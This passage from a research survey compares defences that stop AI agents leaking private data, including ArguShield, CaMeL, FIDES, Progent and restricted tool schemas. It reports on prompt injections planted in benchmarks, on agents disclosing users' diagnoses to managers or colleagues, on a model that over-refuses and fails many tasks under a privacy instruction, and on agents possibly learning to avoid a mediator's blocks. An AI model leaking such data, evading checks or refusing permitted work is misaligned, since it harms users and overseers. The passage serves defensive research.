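- Value provenance is where the value came from. A value that the user gave in the current request has a better claim than one the agent copied from a stored profile, an earlier tool result or a web page.
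- Task relevance is whether the task requires the value, would merely benefit from it, or gives no reason to include it.
- Disclosure boundary is whether this recipient should have the value for this purpose.

Fixed rules then turn the results into one of three decisions. Keep sends the value, Ask holds it back until the user approves, and Hide removes it. Suppose Dana's assistant fills in a hotel booking with her dates, the phone number from her profile and "has epilepsy" in the notes. The software would probably keep the dates, ask about the phone number and hide the diagnosis.

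The trial used 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Half were "high-risk", with stricter limits on who could receive what. Four models ran the tasks with no protection, with a privacy instruction in the prompt, and with the software. In the table, "unauthorized release" means sending a value without asking when the annotators had marked it Ask or Hide. The figures are averages over the four models.

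| Protection | Unauthorized release, standard | Unauthorized release, high-risk | Tasks completed, standard | Tasks completed, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction | under 4% | under 4% | 75% | 69% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

The instruction reduced unauthorized release at least as much as the software did, but agents failed many more tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed only 55% of the standard tasks and 48% of the high-risk ones. An agent that knew which values a tool needed would have left out the rest and finished the task, so DeepSeek seems to have become reluctant to disclose anything. Qwen3.7-Plus came much closer to doing this, releasing almost nothing it shouldn't have while still completing about 86% of its tasks.

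The comparison favours ArguShield a little, because its success figures are based on the assumption that the user approves every value the task requires, while the instructed agents got no such help. But ArguShield still completed 93% of tasks when simulated users rejected every request, so approval explains little of its advantage. A more serious problem is that the software uses each task's success criteria to judge relevance, and Dana's request for a hotel would not come with such criteria.

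Removing the disclosure-boundary check increased unauthorized release the most, and removing the provenance check also increased it sharply. Removing the relevance check hardly changed release but led to more questions from the software. Information about the recipient therefore mattered a great deal, although here it was in the software and not necessarily in the model.

The software also worked on tasks from elsewhere. In the 26 tasks built on real MCP servers, the number with a leak fell from 24 to 1. On 123 tasks from AgentDAM, a privacy benchmark for web agents, the share with a leak fell from 80% to 20%, and task completion fell from 97% to 94%. On the main benchmark, most of what still got through was mild. The software wrongly released about half of the preferences and scheduling details it should have held back, but only 1% to 2% of medical, financial and similarly serious facts.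 (Another breakdown in the paper puts the rate for medical facts at 8%.)

### Restricting which data can reach which tool

According to capability theory, enforced restrictions are better than labels, and three systems from 2025 apply related ideas to agents. The restrictions in these systems hold whatever the model's goals, though the designers mainly wanted to stop prompt injection.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides the agent's work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the untrusted material that tools return, and it writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks these tags and allows or denies the call. *Can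 CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that blocks `send_email` when the text derives from private data and the recipient has no right to read it.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, uses similar labels. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

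readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Its confidentiality policy allows a call to send data only if

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

Suppose Dana, her manager and Tom may read her work calendar, while only Dana and her neurologist may read a letter from the clinic. Only Dana may read both, so only she may read a summary of the two, and the policy would stop the assistant from sending it to Tom. Rewording "epilepsy" as "seizures" would make no difference, because the label depends on the summary's sources, not its wording. This avoids the problem that paraphrasing causes for ordinary taint tracking. But a summary containing only travel dates would get the same label.

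Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, uses rules about tool names and arguments. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request. For Dana, it might allow `send_message` only when the recipient is Tom. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more, and a solver, which checks logical conditions exactly, compares the calls they allow with the calls allowed before. If

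calls allowed by new rules ⊆ calls allowed by old rules

then the change takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval, which a person or a preset rule can give.

All three systems greatly reduced successful attacks, but their drawbacks differed widely. The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions.

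| System | Attacks that succeeded without it | With it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer completed, on a different benchmark |
| FIDES, using GPT-4o | 152 attacks | 0 | Average completion fell from 84% to 50% |
| Progent, using GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little or no loss |

CaMeL lowered performance less with stronger models, by an average of 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without data policies, so they tested only the separation of planning from reading, not the rules about who may read what. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that switching those policies on halved CaMeL's success rate on 16 banking tasks, to 37.5%. Randori, a newer system, avoided nearly all of that loss and resisted attacks in all but 2 of 1,296 runs.

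Protecting each agent separately also leaves messages between agents open to attack. When one CaMeL agent puts retrieved text into its instructions to another, the second agent treats the whole message as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the interface so that one agent calls another with separate arguments for instructions and data, and the software rejects instructions that contain anything derived from a tool's output. The remaining attacks then failed, and task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

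### Leaks without an attacker

These systems would help Dana less. Costa and colleagues treat the user's own messages as public by default, so if Dana mentioned her epilepsy in the chat, FIDES would let the assistant include it in a search query. A developer could choose a stricter label, but everything the model wrote after reading her message would also carry that label, so the assistant could hardly search at all.

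*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft paper, uses a policy that lets a sending tool run if every recipient may read the data or if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues justify the second condition on the grounds that a disclosure made in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional". This is reasonable when the danger is an attacker, but if Dana's assistant volunteers her diagnosis to Tom, the disclosure is a mistake even though the context is trusted. Progent would probably allow this disclosure too, since the messaging rule in its main example fixes the recipient but accepts any text.

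Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, start from a case much more like Dana's. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The calendar agent moves the meeting and reveals the sensitive details of the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring MCP servers to label what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. Rules would then block some data flows, require or allow others, and send doubtful ones to the user. For example, a rule could stop private data from reaching any tool labelled as writing to outside systems.

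They tested the idea in Alloy, a program for exploring formal models, but have not yet tried it with live agents. In the model, the rules removed the leak and still let the agent reschedule the meeting and notify people. Developers could also repeat an old mistake when they label their tools. If they marked `web_search` read-only, as MCP's hints encourage, a rule about writing to outside systems would not apply to it.

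MCP itself provides little security information to build on. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that a server has no field for declaring how sensitive the data it handles may be. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found security information in only 7% of tool descriptions.

### One email tool in three versions

A developer can also change the tool itself. Suppose Dana needs a day off to see her neurologist and asks her assistant to arrange it with her manager. (In Li and Xu's tests, a similar request led all three models to tell the manager about the user's panic attacks.) The developer could offer any of these tools:

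```
send_email(to, body)
send_to_manager(body)
request_day_off(date)
```

| Tool | What the server fixes | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Nothing | Any text the agent can write, to any address |
| `send_to_manager` | The recipient | The diagnosis, or anything else the agent knows, to the manager and anyone else with access to that mailbox |
| `request_day_off` | The recipient and the kind of content | The date, the fact that Dana wants it off, and any pattern across her requests |

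The second tool prevents the assistant from writing to the wrong Tom, but not from revealing the diagnosis to the manager, who is perhaps the last person Dana wants to tell. The third doesn't let the assistant include an explanation. It still isn't perfectly private, because a day off every third Tuesday might match a particular clinic's schedule.

The third tool also works only if the server really insists on a date. Its input schema could be:

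```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "date": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$" }
  },
  "required": ["date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The pattern accepts only digits and hyphens, and the last line forbids extra fields. Without the pattern, the agent could write "3 June, epilepsy clinic" as the date.

Costa and colleagues rank types of data by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers at the bottom, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. If a field accepts N different values, one call can send at most log₂ N bits through it. For a date in the next year, that is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Fifty characters of lower-case letters and spaces could carry about 238 bits. Counting bits is useful for stopping an attacker who wants to smuggle out a document, but it is a poor measure of harm to Dana, because a one-bit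 field called `has_epilepsy` would reveal her diagnosis.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a program that sets length limits automatically from a tool's schema, so nobody has to write a policy for each tool. It limits optional text fields to 50 characters, and fields with names such as `note`, `comment` or `description` to 100. But a short private fact such as "Dana has epilepsy", at 17 characters, fits within either limit. The `body` field in the first two email tools would probably escape both limits, because it is required and has an ordinary name. The program relies on a surface cue, as PraisonAI does when it guesses a tool's labels from its name. Chinaei did not measure the effect of the length limits alone. They seem most likely to help with long summaries, such as the ones that carried so much private data into tickets and handoffs.

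Narrowing one tool may also just shift the leak to another. An assistant with both `request_day_off` and `send_email` might request the date with the first and explain the reason with the second. A fair comparison of the three versions would therefore include runs with and without a general messaging tool.

### Lost flexibility, policies and approvals

An agent can't use `request_day_off` to ask for half a day, give a reason when the employer requires one, or answer a manager who suggests another date. A developer could add a tool for each of these, but the list would soon get long. The developer could instead keep a general email tool for unusual cases and have Dana approve each message, but would then have to decide how often to interrupt her.

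Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unfair to secure agents. Those tests counted a blocked call as a failure, yet let the unprotected agent act without any approval, whereas many real products ask the user before a consequential action. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tries to plan around its restrictions. They compared agents on AgentDojo by how many approvals each needed, with o3-mini as the model:

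| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when a call breaks a data policy | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks. Restrictions can therefore reduce interruptions, because the software needs approval only for calls it can't clear by itself.

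People who see too many requests may start approving them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on this effect but did not test it. In the *ArguShield* trial, the software asked a simulated user to approve the release of about a fifth of values. Rejecting every request lowered task success by only about 4 points, which suggests that most of the requests were unnecessary. If a tired user approved everything, those values would be released, but the reported leak rates would not change because they count only values sent without asking. Progent asks less often. Only 6% of its rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, and the 1.0% attack rate is already based on the user approving all of them.

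Someone also has to write the policies. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) calls labels and clearances the main policy burden in its system and compares this burden with those of FIDES and CaMeL. The system gives worst-case labels to tools that run on someone else's server, which makes those tools less useful. In the FIDES trial, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a company protecting real email wouldn't have a list of attacks to work from.

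*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Having a model write them makes security depend on the model's judgement again. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. The model that wrote the policies had apparently relied on the same surface cues that can mislead an agent.

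Checking a plan before it runs could catch some mistakes earlier. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, tests every path through a CaMeL plan against rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If the plan fails, CaMeLoT returns the reason and the model tries again. But CaMeLoT can reject safe plans, and someone still has to decide whom to trust.

### A safe result without a careful model

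None of these results shows that a model understands who receives its data. The chance that private data reaches a sink is

P(data reaches sink) = P(agent writes it in a call) × P(system delivers it, given that the agent wrote it)

Mediation and restricted permissions mostly reduce the second factor. On ArguShield's standard tasks, unauthorized release fell from 84% to 9%. If the agents' drafts stayed the same, the software let through about a tenth of what they would have sent. Blocking calls in *Mind the GAP* reduced leaks without detectably reducing attempts. With `request_day_off`, even an agent that wrote random text could not reveal Dana's diagnosis.

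An instruction changes what the model decides, so its effect is more informative about the model, but the reason for the change can be unclear. DeepSeek's failures, for example, suggest general reluctance more than attention to the recipient. SafeKeep's plain-text check also changes what the model decides, but only about harmful requests.

PRUDENTIA is the most relevant evidence because it adds each tool's policy to its description, including whether the tool sends data out. Its agent needed fewer approvals than FIDES under the same enforcement. Models can evidently use information about a tool's restrictions when they plan. However, Kolluri and colleagues also added a planning step, worked examples and a way for the user to vouch for a piece of data, so the descriptions may explain only part of the reduction. Even if a model learns that the software will stop a call, it may not consider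 who would have read the message.

Researchers could still run the label-by-sink test with a mediator in place if they count attempts and hide the mediator's edits from the agent, which might otherwise learn to avoid the block.
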